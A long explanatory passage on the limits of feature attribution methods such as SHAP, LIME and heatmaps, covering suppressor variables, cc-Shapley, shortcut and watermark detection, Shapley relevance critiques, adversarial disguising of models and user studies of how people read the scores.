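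According to Haufe and colleagues, people assume that a high score means the feature is linked to the outcome whenever they use scores to check a model against expert knowledge, search for scientific findings or decide what to change in the world. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP don't guarantee this link. Using a simpler model doesn't help. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out that the formula $x_1-x_2$ is easy to read, but its weights of 1 and −1 make the two features look equally important. Keeping only the top features doesn't solve the problem either, since Wilming and colleagues show that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

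Common tests of faithfulness don't catch this problem. They typically remove the features with the highest scores and check whether the model gets worse. In the four-case example, the best possible model without the suppressor is right only 75% of the time, so giving the suppressor a high score would improve a method's result on these tests.

Some methods do give the suppressor a zero. One of them, Pattern, replaces each feature's weight in a linear model with the covariance between the feature and the model's output, a measure of how much the two rise and fall together. In the example, this gives 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Another approach is to remove the correlations from the data before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compared several ways to do this on a two-feature problem, and only partial regression removed the suppressor's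 influence.

However, checking each feature on its own can miss features that predict the outcome only in combination. Suppose two independent features are each 1 or −1 at random, and the outcome is their product. Neither feature alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. A method with the statistical association property would have to give both a score of zero, which seems wrong.

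*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes a feature's association with the outcome on its own from its association once other features are known, and shows that neither implies the other. The property concerns only the first kind. The suppressor and the two multiplied features have only the second kind, although most people would call the multiplied features important and the suppressor unimportant.

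### Should a faithful score credit a suppressor?

Defenders of SHAP can reply that a suppressor should get a nonzero score. The model computes $x_1-x_2$, so changing $x_2$ alone changes the output, and a score of zero for $x_2$ would leave out half of the formula. On this view, the scores are what Chen and colleagues call "true to the model", and it is a mistake to read them as facts about the data.

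This is a good account of what interventional SHAP measures, but by this account the scores cannot establish the second claim. The remaining dispute is about what "important" should mean. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reserves the word for features that are statistically related to the outcome. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes several ways a feature can be unimportant, including no role in the function, no association with the outcome and no causal effect on it.

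Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. In the example, the output always equals the signal, so knowing the second feature doesn't help guess the output. The model takes in the noise only to make its predictions independent of it.

Suppose men and women are equally able on average, but an employer's test understates women's ability by 10 points. The best model of ability therefore adds 10 points to women's test results. If half of the applicants are women, the interventional attribution score for sex is +5 for every woman and −5 for every man. An auditor might conclude that the model favours women, although it treats men and women of equal ability alike. The attribution score correctly shows that the model uses sex. To find out why, the auditor needs to know how the test relates to ability, and the model doesn't contain that information.

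### Adding causal knowledge

In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) propose a version of the Shapley value that considers features together but gives suppressors no credit. They use it to explain the outcome itself, rather than a particular model's output.

In their main example, a doctor measures patients' blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patients have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Glucose follows the formula

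$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, $Y$ is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is random noise. Carbohydrate intake averages 60, and 15% of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they ate. For a glucose reading of 135, these assumptions give the following probabilities.

| Carbohydrates at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
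|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% |
| 60 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

A large breakfast explains the high reading, so the doctor has less reason to suspect diabetes. For the patient who ate 100, the conditional Shapley scores are +3.6 percentage points for glucose and −18.3 for breakfast, which together account for the fall from 15% to 0.3%. But a reader could easily take the −18.3 to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

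Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated among all patients, and become related only among patients with the same glucose reading. Glucose is a collider, a variable that two others both affect, and holding a collider fixed can create an association between its causes. To avoid this, cc-Shapley treats the other features as if someone had set their values, instead of merely observing them. The contribution of feature $X_j$ when the features in $S$ are known becomes

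$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid X_j,\,do(S)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(S)\bigr].$$

If someone artificially set a patient's glucose to 135, the reading would not be evidence about diabetes, so there would be no evidence for breakfast to explain away. Breakfast therefore scores 0. But setting breakfast has the same effect on the calculation as observing it, so glucose keeps its score of +3.6. The two scores no longer add up to −14.7, so cc-Shapley does not satisfy completeness.

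Martin and Haufe found a similar reversal in a second simulation, where ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective against diabetes and cc-Shapley did not. They also predicted the amount of one protein in cells from the amounts of others. For the protein PKC, the ordinary scores were mixed or negative, while the cc-Shapley scores were slightly positive, in line with PKC's relationship to the outcome when it is considered alone.

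A positive cc-Shapley score still doesn't establish the third claim. Glucose scores +3.6 in the example, but diabetes raises glucose, so lowering the reading would not cure the diabetes.

The method also requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, including the outcome. Martin and Haufe assume that the graph is correct and that no hidden variable affects two of the variables in it. An algorithm can find the graph from data in special cases, such as when relationships are linear and the noise does not follow a bell curve. Otherwise, drawing it usually takes expert knowledge, and a scientist who can draw it already knows much of what they might have hoped to learn from the scores. The method also needs two new models for every combination of a feature and a set of other features, so it is impractical for long lists of features. It is unsuitable for images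 because the same pixel can show an ear in one picture and grass in the next.

### Scores presented as research findings

Many researchers draw conclusions about the world from a model's attribution scores without any causal graph. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched more than 700 business papers that cited SHAP or LIME and identified 150 that used them to explain a model. Of those 150 papers, 42% clearly treated the scores as facts about the data, and another 15% used ambiguous language. Top journals published 109 of the 150 papers and 76% of those with the clear error, so about 44% of the papers in top journals made it.

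Some papers said a positive SHAP value showed a "facilitative effect" on the outcome. Others ranked features by their importance to the outcome, or recommended that policymakers act on the highest-scoring ones. One proposed machine learning with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS" (ordinary least squares, the standard form of linear regression).

These authors were in effect reading scores as marginal effects, or how much the outcome changes when a feature changes. To test this reading, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with a known linear rule for approval, and trained a neural network that predicted approval correctly 86% of the time. For one approved applicant, SHAP ranked late payments first, although credit score had the largest effect in the true rule. SHAP also gave being married a negative score, although it slightly helped applicants under that rule.

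They then simulated 100 more datasets, with independent features and no noise in the outcome. When there were more than 20 features, the sign of the SHAP score generally matched the sign of the true effect less than half the time. LIME scores had the correct sign about half the time.

As with income in the lender's formula, the sign of a score flips for everyone below the mean. If features are spread evenly around the mean, the scores will have the "wrong" sign in about half of the cases, even when the model is perfect. The experiment shows that researchers cannot read the sign of a score as the direction of an effect, but it gives little evidence about whether SHAP explains models correctly.

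Dividing each score by the distance from the mean corrects the flipped signs. In the loan simulation, it raised the average rank correlation between the scores and the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6. But the signs for being married and for having a cosigner became less accurate. These two features were correlated, and a network can predict well even if it splits the effects of correlated features incorrectly. Even with a nearly perfect network, with an AUC of 0.99 (where 1 means ranking every approved applicant above every rejected one), the scores did not all have the right sign. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the scores only to suggest hypotheses, then test these by other means.

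According to Sarpong and Commey, published research has claimed that a feature caused the prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". They say no standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions.

They cite no papers that made these statements, so the list isn't evidence of how common the statements are. The first is less clearly wrong than the others, since Janzing and colleagues argue that the numbers entered into a model cause its output. The lender's formula refutes the second, because debt scored −4 for the applicant while each extra unit of debt lowers the output by 2, and the suppressor refutes the third.

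### What drives the scores in images

In photographs, the scores may depend more on how a feature looks than on whether it is informative. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They prepared three sets of training data from the same pictures by adding a translucent watermark:

- in the confounded set, to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats
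- in the balanced set, to half of each
- in the third set, to none.

They trained convolutional neural networks, a standard design for images, on each set. The networks trained on confounded data learned to rely on the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test pictures but dropped to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on balanced data had an AUC of about 0.89 in both tests.

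The researchers then explained each network's predictions for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. They used a gradient-based form of SHAP, Integrated Gradients, and three methods that pass the output back through the network's layers: Deconvolution and two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). For each picture, they divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermark's area by the average for the whole picture.

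This ratio was around 2 when the watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent, regardless of which data the network was trained on. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained.

| Factor | Variation explained, across the five methods |
|---|---|
| Watermark present in the test picture or not | 45–67% |
| Network trained on confounded or balanced data | 2–3% |
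| Network trained on any of the three sets | 8–31% |

The second row doesn't show the large effect we'd expect if the scores mainly reflected what was informative. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't involve the network. The watermark stood out even for networks that had never seen one in training, although an earlier study had taken a highlighted watermark as a sign that a model relied on it.

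Clark and colleagues next reversed the colour coding, so that 0 stood for white instead of black. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate as before. But with the gradient-based form of SHAP and one variant of LRP, the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. The same happened with Integrated Gradients, except for the networks trained without watermarks. The baseline, which by default is an input of all zeros, probably explains much of this. The scores depend on how far the input is from the baseline, and a pale watermark is far from black but close to white.

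A second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, varied the lightness of the whole picture. Four of the five methods gave more importance to lightness when the picture was brighter, whether or not lightness had been informative in training.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores are largely independent of the model, but their results support this less strongly than the claim about informativeness. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had them, with an AUC of 0.87 instead of 0.90 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The watermark evidently affected their outputs, so a score that accurately reflected the model should have given it some importance. The study also tested only one type of network and used each method's default settings.

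## Do scores reveal when a model relies on the wrong feature?

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that an image classifier recognised many horses by a photographer's copyright tag in the corner of the picture. This discovery made watermarks a standard test for importance scores. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but should not decide the classification. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.

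Developers look for shortcuts because a model that depends on one will fail when the shortcut disappears. Auditors checking for a forbidden feature have a similar task, but they usually know which feature to look for, while developers often do not.

### The watermark in the horse pictures

The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture before classifying it. Its average precision on horses from a public benchmark was 80%, compared with 82% for a neural network, so the test results did not reveal a problem.

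Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heatmaps of both models' scores with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner for the Fisher vector model. The researchers looked through the photographs and found that about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag at the bottom, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

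They tested the suspicion by editing pictures. When they removed the tag from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the model's output changed from "car" to "horse".

The heatmap showed the researchers where to look, but they still had to recognise the bright corner as a tag, know that a tag should not matter, and edit the pictures to see whether it did. Those edits are the main evidence that the model relied on the tag. A highlighted watermark is weak evidence by itself, because Clark and colleagues found that LRP with the same settings highlights watermarks whether or not a network has learned to rely on them. In the horse study, however, the scores did differ between the two models, since the neural network's heatmap highlighted the animal instead of the tag.

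In the same study, the researchers inspected heatmaps for all 20 kinds of object in the benchmark and missed a shortcut in how the neural network recognised aeroplanes. They then used a program called SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, and found a group that highlighted the edges of the picture. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

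Grouping heatmaps therefore solves part of the problem, because nobody has to spot the pattern in a single picture. But Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, found that SpRAy struggled when the shortcut was complex or when very few pictures broke the pattern, which is when a developer most needs help. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that audits can miss shortcuts that appear in different places in different pictures, or only in some groups of pictures.

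### Tests with planted faults

A single success does not show how often a method would miss a fault. To measure that, researchers need models whose faults they already know, so they create the faults themselves.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of trained networks with random ones. This destroys what a network has learned, so an explanation of the network should change too. The plain gradient changed, but Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient while dropping negative signals on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap as before. Its heatmaps evidently depended more on the picture than on the network. A method can pass this test and still fail to reveal a model's faults, because the test only checks whether the heatmap changes with the weights.

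*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), also led by Adebayo, tested heatmaps on several kinds of fault. The heatmaps could show that a network relied on the background of a picture, but they did not reliably identify mislabeled training examples. People who had to decide whether a network was defective relied mainly on its predictions rather than the heatmaps.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied what happens when a developer, unlike the researchers in these tests, doesn't know what to look for (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of children's hands, and added a hospital tag to every training picture of a child before puberty. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other pictures made it switch its answer to "before puberty" more than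 85% of the time. A normal network switched less than 10% of the time.

The similarity measure used to compare the heatmaps is close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. Values from 0.5 to 0.7 counted as moderate similarity, and values above 0.75 as high.

| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on a tagged X-ray, and an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
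| Normal network on a tagged X-ray, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal networks on an X-ray without a tag | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All three methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it. But they highlighted it only somewhat less when the network didn't use it, so a developer could easily conclude that a sound network was faulty. Guided Backpropagation matched the ideal map best in both cases, which fits the earlier finding that its heatmaps mostly reflect the picture.

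The last row is about a developer who has no tagged pictures. Guided Backpropagation produced very similar heatmaps for the faulty and normal networks, so nothing would alert the developer. The other methods produced heatmaps that differed between the two networks, but Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that they don't reveal the fault. That conclusion is reasonable, but the similarity figures alone don't establish it. A stronger reason is that a developer usually has only one network and no normal copy to compare it with.

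The researchers repeated the experiment with stripes and with a blurred background. Every method performed poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there. This matters because people cannot see some shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites networks that can identify a person's sex and race from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot say which features reveal them. A heatmap of such a scan might highlight the right area without helping anybody understand why that area matters.

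Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). When participants saw only predictions, their median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps lowered the median to 3, whether or not participants had been warned about possible shortcuts, so people became more hesitant but did not reject the classifier. The only group with a median below 3 had both a warning and a different tool, TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

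### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain the necessary information even if people can't see it. For each of three shortcuts (a small square, a stripe, and noise spread over the whole picture), they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal networks on drawings of simple shapes. They also trained a second model to predict whether a heatmap came from a faulty network, and tested it on heatmaps from networks that weren't used in its training. Random guessing would be right half the time.

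| Shortcut | Correct guesses, all pictures | Correct guesses, pictures of the affected class without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 84% |
| Stripe | 83% | 90% |
| Noise | 72% | 86% |

The last column shows that a heatmap can reveal a fault even when the shortcut is missing from the picture. It also weakens the idea that invisible shortcuts leave no trace, because the noise covered every pixel. Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the earlier similarity measure because, in their tests, heatmaps of pure random noise scored above 0.96, close to the scores of ideal heatmaps.

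However, the second model had learned from 70 normal networks and 70 faulty ones with the same shortcut. A developer who doesn't suspect a fault has no such collection. The experiment shows that the information exists, but not that a developer could find it without already knowing the fault.

A small example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also suggests that a heatmap can highlight the place where a shortcut feature would be, even when the feature is missing. A network learned to treat a white square in the corner as a sign of a car. Its accuracy was 98% on pictures with the square and 63% on pictures without it. Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from one of the network's later layers, was brightest at the corner in all of the pictures with the square and in 92% of those without it. A gradient heatmap was brightest there in 96% and 56% of the pictures, respectively. This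 is probably because an empty corner is also evidence that the picture does not show a car. But a developer who saw a bright spot on an empty corner would still have to guess what was missing.

Another approach is to look for predictions with unusual scores. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take both a picture and a text, and measures how much each contributes to a prediction. On medical images with written reports, the text normally accounted for 72% of the importance. After the researchers planted a hospital marker in the picture as a shortcut, the picture accounted for 78%. This change perfectly separated predictions with the shortcut from normal ones, as did a competing method based on Shapley values.

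The test used only 10 inputs per group on the medical data, and kept only those where the researchers had confirmed that the model followed the shortcut. The approach also works only if the shortcut is rare. If the shortcut affected most predictions, the scores it produced would be the normal pattern and wouldn't stand out.

### Most methods lose to a blank map

In a 2023 benchmark, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on a network with planted triggers, which are patterns that make the network give a particular wrong answer whenever they appear in a picture. The correct heatmap was 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere, and the researchers scored each method by its heatmap's average distance from the correct one. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which ignores the network, and a blank map of zeros.

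Most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except one lost to the blank map on nearly every picture. The exception was a simple 2013 method that covers one patch of the picture at a time and records how the output changes.

A heatmap can have a higher error than a blank map and still reveal the trigger. Suppose the trigger covers 5% of the picture. The blank map is wrong by 1 on those pixels and correct everywhere else, so its average error is 0.05. A heatmap that gives the trigger a perfect 1 but averages 0.1 elsewhere has an error of 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, yet anyone looking at it would see the trigger at once. Casper makes the same point, that a heatmap can be informative even if it doesn't highlight exactly the trigger.

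Casper adds that the blank map is still easy to beat, since a method could do so by highlighting one pixel of the trigger and leaving the rest blank. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that heatmaps contain a lot of clutter, but it does not measure how often a person would overlook the trigger.

### When a feature that matters scores zero

An auditor checking whether a lender's model uses sex might find that sex has an attribution score of zero even though it affects the model's decisions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that this can happen even with exact Shapley values, so sampling error is not the only cause.

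They start from a strict idea of what it means for a feature to matter. Take a case $v$ with the prediction $f(v)$. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if fixing those features at their values in $v$ guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take:

$$x_S=v_S\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=f(v)\quad\text{for every input } x.$$

A sufficient set of features is minimal if removing any feature from it would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to the case if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

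Their example has three features, each either 0 or 1:

$$f(x)=(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee(\neg x_1\wedge x_3)$$

The symbols $\wedge$, $\vee$ and $\neg$ mean "and", "or" and "not". The output equals $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1, and $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. Suppose $x_1$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, $x_2$ is 1 for a high income, and $x_3$ is 1 for large savings. The lender approves men with high incomes and women with large savings. All eight combinations of the three features are equally common.

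Two men with large savings apply for a loan. The one with a high income gets it, and the one with a low income does not. The table shows the chance of approval when only some features are known.

| Features known | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| sex | ½ | ½ |
| income | ¾ | ¼ |
| savings | ¾ | ¾ |
| sex and income | 1 | 0 |
| sex and savings | ½ | ½ |
| income and savings | 1 | ½ |
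| all three | 1 | 0 |

For the approved man, the Shapley value of sex is

$$\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac13(1-1)=0.$$

Learning his sex raises the chance of approval if his income is already known and lowers it by the same amount if his savings are known, so the two effects cancel. Yet sex is relevant under the definition above, because being a man with a high income guarantees approval, but neither fact alone does.

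For the refused man, the scores are −¼ for sex, −⅜ for income and +⅛ for savings. His sex and low income are together enough for a refusal, and they form the only minimal sufficient set. His savings are irrelevant, but they still get a positive score.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, then proved that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three. The problem is therefore not limited to tiny examples, but the proof doesn't show how common it is in models people actually train.

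*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even simpler example with two features. The output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second feature is 1 and −0.5 if the second feature is 0. The average output is 0.75.

When both features are 1, the output is 1. Changing the first feature would raise the output to 1.5, while changing the second would have no effect. Yet the first feature scores 0, and the second gets the entire 0.25 difference between the output and its expected value of 0.75. The first feature scores 0 because its score is an average over the two orders in which the features can be revealed. Revealing it first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and revealing it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two changes cancel.

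### Is that the right test of relevance?

Létoffé and colleagues call Shapley scores misleading whenever a relevant feature gets a score of zero or an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score. Their criticism therefore depends on how they define relevance, and there are other reasonable definitions.

The refused man's savings have a nonzero score, although they could not have changed his result while he remained a man with a low income. That score is defensible because the lender does use savings to decide about women, which is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the formula uses. The approved man's zero for sex is also defensible, since the lender would have approved him as a woman too. The scores in the two-feature example are harder to defend, because changing the feature with a zero score changes the output and changing the other one does not. A defender can still reply that a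 Shapley value explains the gap between the output and the average output, and does not predict the effect of changing a feature.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the value function with one that is 1 if the known features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. For the two men, this gives the following scores.

| Applicant | Scores | Sex | Income | Savings |
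|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, approved | Usual | 0 | ⅜ | ⅛ |
| High income, approved | Corrected | ⅙ | ⅔ | ⅙ |
| Low income, refused | Usual | −¼ | −⅜ | ⅛ |
| Low income, refused | Corrected | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The corrected scores match relevance exactly, but they are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature counted for or against someone. They are also hard to compute. For complex models, the software checks whether a set of features is sufficient only on a sample of cases, so the guarantee holds only for that sample.

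Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from the two kinds of score on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They report "essentially no correlation", which is too strong, because the average overlap was 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits but 0.84 and 0.70 for the two decision trees. A low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things, but not which one an auditor should use.

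The simplest protection for this lender's auditor is to score many applicants. Sex scores zero for the half whose income and savings are both high or both low, and ¼ or −¼ for everyone else, so averaging the absolute values of the scores would reveal that the model relies on sex. The auditor could also change each applicant's sex in the data and run the model again, which would reverse the decision only for applicants whose score for sex is ¼ or −¼.

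A nonzero score is more informative than a zero. The interventional version gives exactly zero to features the model never uses, so if the exact score for sex is not zero, the model uses sex. In practice, the auditor has to allow for estimation error. Huang and Marques-Silva ran the SHAP software on 3,200 cases from small models with 6 to 10 features, and its ranking agreed completely with the exact one in only 3.5% of them. A small score doesn't prove that a feature is harmless, because Bilodeau and colleagues found that SHAP did little better than guessing at whether a small change in a feature would affect the output. Even if the score for sex is zero, the model may still rely on stand-ins for sex. The conditional version may credit those stand-ins, but it cannot distinguish them from sex itself.

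### When the audited party controls the model

So far, we have assumed that the auditor is dealing with an honest lender. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a developer can disguise a classifier that decides by race alone so that its LIME and SHAP scores look innocuous.

A clean score is not evidence of fairness when the audited party controls the model. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 30% chance that a lender discriminates. If a lender that discriminates is as likely as a fair one to produce clean scores, those scores should leave the auditor's estimate at 30%. An incriminating score would still be evidence of discrimination, since a lender has no reason to fake one.

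Even without an explanation, the auditor could expose a classifier that decides by race alone by comparing its decisions for people of different races. Less extreme cases are harder because a difference in approval rates can also come from income or other features related to race. The auditor then needs to know how the model reached its decisions.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Sebastian Bordt and colleagues distinguish situations where the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it want the same thing, such as when a developer debugs a model, from those where their interests conflict, such as when a lender refuses an applicant. They argue that when interests conflict, the explainer can choose the method and settings that give a convenient answer. The recipient cannot show that the answer is wrong, because there is no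 agreed correct explanation to compare it with.

A lender can change which feature ranks first without tampering with the model, by choosing a different attribution method. For the applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 6, the interventional version ranked debt first and the conditional version ranked income first, and both are standard methods. A lender that preferred to talk about debt could report the interventional scores without saying anything false. A regulator could limit this choice by fixing the method and the baseline in advance, but that would not help against a lender that disguises the model itself.

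Slack and colleagues' result requires a developer who sets out to deceive. It does not show that ordinary training produces models whose use of a feature is hidden from LIME and SHAP, and developers checking their own work have no reason to build such a model. In the same experiments, both methods identified race as the important feature when the classifier was not disguised. For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the other features an average of 0. But that classifier used only race, which is about the easiest case an auditor could face.

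## Do people read the scores correctly?

An auditor can misread attribution scores even when the lender is honest and the scores are exact. Researchers often test for this with a task called forward simulation. Participants study some cases, each with the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the model's outputs for new cases. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. The task therefore measures how well people understand the model, not whether they make better decisions with its help.

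Participants who see the importance scores for new cases can sometimes predict the model's decisions without understanding its formula. Suppose a lender refuses everyone whose credit score is below 5, and a participant knows that the average credit score is 7. If an applicant's income and debt have importance scores of −3 and −4, the participant can work out that 7 − 3 − 4 = 0 and correctly predict a refusal, without knowing how the formula treats income or debt. If the researcher hides the importance scores and gives only the applicant's income and debt, the participant needs some idea of the formula.

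### Do more faithful scores teach people more?

Developers often compare explanation methods by their faithfulness, assuming that people learn more from more faithful explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. They wanted a task that nobody could solve from general knowledge, so they generated wiggly lines of 200 points and added a peak or a valley, 30 points wide, at a random place in each. A simulated AI labelled a line Class A if the added shape was a peak and Class B if it was a valley. The lines already had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so participants could not tell by eye which one had determined the label.

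The researchers laid a heatmap over each line, in the style of importance scores, to show participants where to look. The fully correct heatmap highlighted the added peak or valley. In the other versions, the highlighted region was shifted sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the true one. The heatmap marked a place on the line without indicating the class. Each participant saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 lines with feedback, and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more without feedback.

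| Overlap with the true region | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people learned almost nothing from the two least correct heatmaps. Lowering heatmap correctness from 70% to 55% made little difference to people's accuracy, and the researchers could rule out a further loss of ten percentage points or more. They could not tell whether 85% correctness was worse than 100%, because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This uncertainty is a problem for developers because competing methods could plausibly differ in correctness by about 15 points.

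Participants were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 lines right, while another group did little better than guessing. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who worked out what to do.

Of the 23 successful participants, 12 named the rule, nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Short written answers are hard to judge, so some participants may have known more than they wrote. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% and 37% of the two groups whose accuracy was close to guessing. Such ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only modestly. This is a reason for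 caution about the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which practitioners reported how much explanations had helped them.

The experiment used no trained model or real explanation method, and it tested only one kind of error. Every group saw a heatmap, so it is unclear whether the worst heatmaps misled people or just didn't help. But the groups differed only in where the highlighting fell, which is an advantage over earlier image experiments by Colin and colleagues. Those experiments found no clear link between measures of faithfulness and people's predictions, but as Baer and colleagues point out, the methods compared produced heatmaps that also differed in appearance and complexity.

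### Adding up the bars

For tables of data, how a chart displays the scores can matter a great deal. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two displays, using models that classified wines, forest land and people's incomes from five features each. One display had unsigned bars, which showed how strongly each feature supported the prediction and left out any evidence against it. The other had signed bars, blue for evidence towards one label and red for evidence towards the other. A third group of participants saw no scores. The 335 participants practised with feedback, then predicted the model's labels both with the bars visible and with the bars hidden.

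| Data | No scores | Unsigned bars, visible | Signed bars, visible | Unsigned bars, hidden | Signed bars, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.4% | 80.1% | 85.8% | 73.7% | 79.7% |
| Forest | 58.0% | 61.7% | 94.7% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Wine | 61.3% | 65.4% | 83.8% | 69.1% | 66.7% |

Visible signed bars significantly improved accuracy on all three datasets. Visible unsigned bars did so only for income.

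Rawshan and colleagues also report that people who had practised with either kind of bar kept a significant advantage after the bars disappeared. But in their own statistical tests, the advantage was significant in only one of six comparisons, for unsigned bars on the wine data. The gap for signed bars on the income data was 11 points but not significant. On the forest data, people who had practised with signed bars fell from 94.7% to 56.6%, slightly below those who had never seen a score.

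People probably did well because the signed bars revealed the label. The forest scores came from SHAP, so they have the completeness property, meaning they add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. Anyone who compares the total length of the red and blue bars can usually name the model's label without knowing anything about the model. High accuracy in this test shows that people can add up a chart, which is useful, but much less than understanding how the model treats elevation or distance to water.

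Before the main study, the researchers asked 20 students to think aloud while doing the task. With signed bars, all of them ended up adding. With unsigned bars, they used several strategies:

- Some guessed which label each feature favoured and then added up the bars.
- Some looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember a case with similar values.
- Some treated the scores themselves as the clue. One student decided that a wine was type 1 whenever vinegar taint had a higher score than alcohol, whatever their actual values.
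- Some became confused, ignored the bars and relied on a few features that seemed to matter.

CoAX is a cognitive model made up of small programs that imitate these strategies. Each program stores past cases and gives more weight to recent and similar ones, as human memory seems to do. The researchers fitted the programs to each participant's 18 answers in a test and chose the best match. When participants could see unsigned bars, the most common strategy was guessing directions and adding, which was also the most accurate. They used it in 37–39% of test sessions, depending on the dataset. But in 22–35% of sessions, people seemed to ignore the scores completely.

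These percentages are approximate because 18 choices between two labels give limited evidence of how a person reasons. Random guessing was the best match for 14.2% of participants. For signed bars, two ordinary machine-learning models matched people's answers better than CoAX on a measure that penalises complexity.

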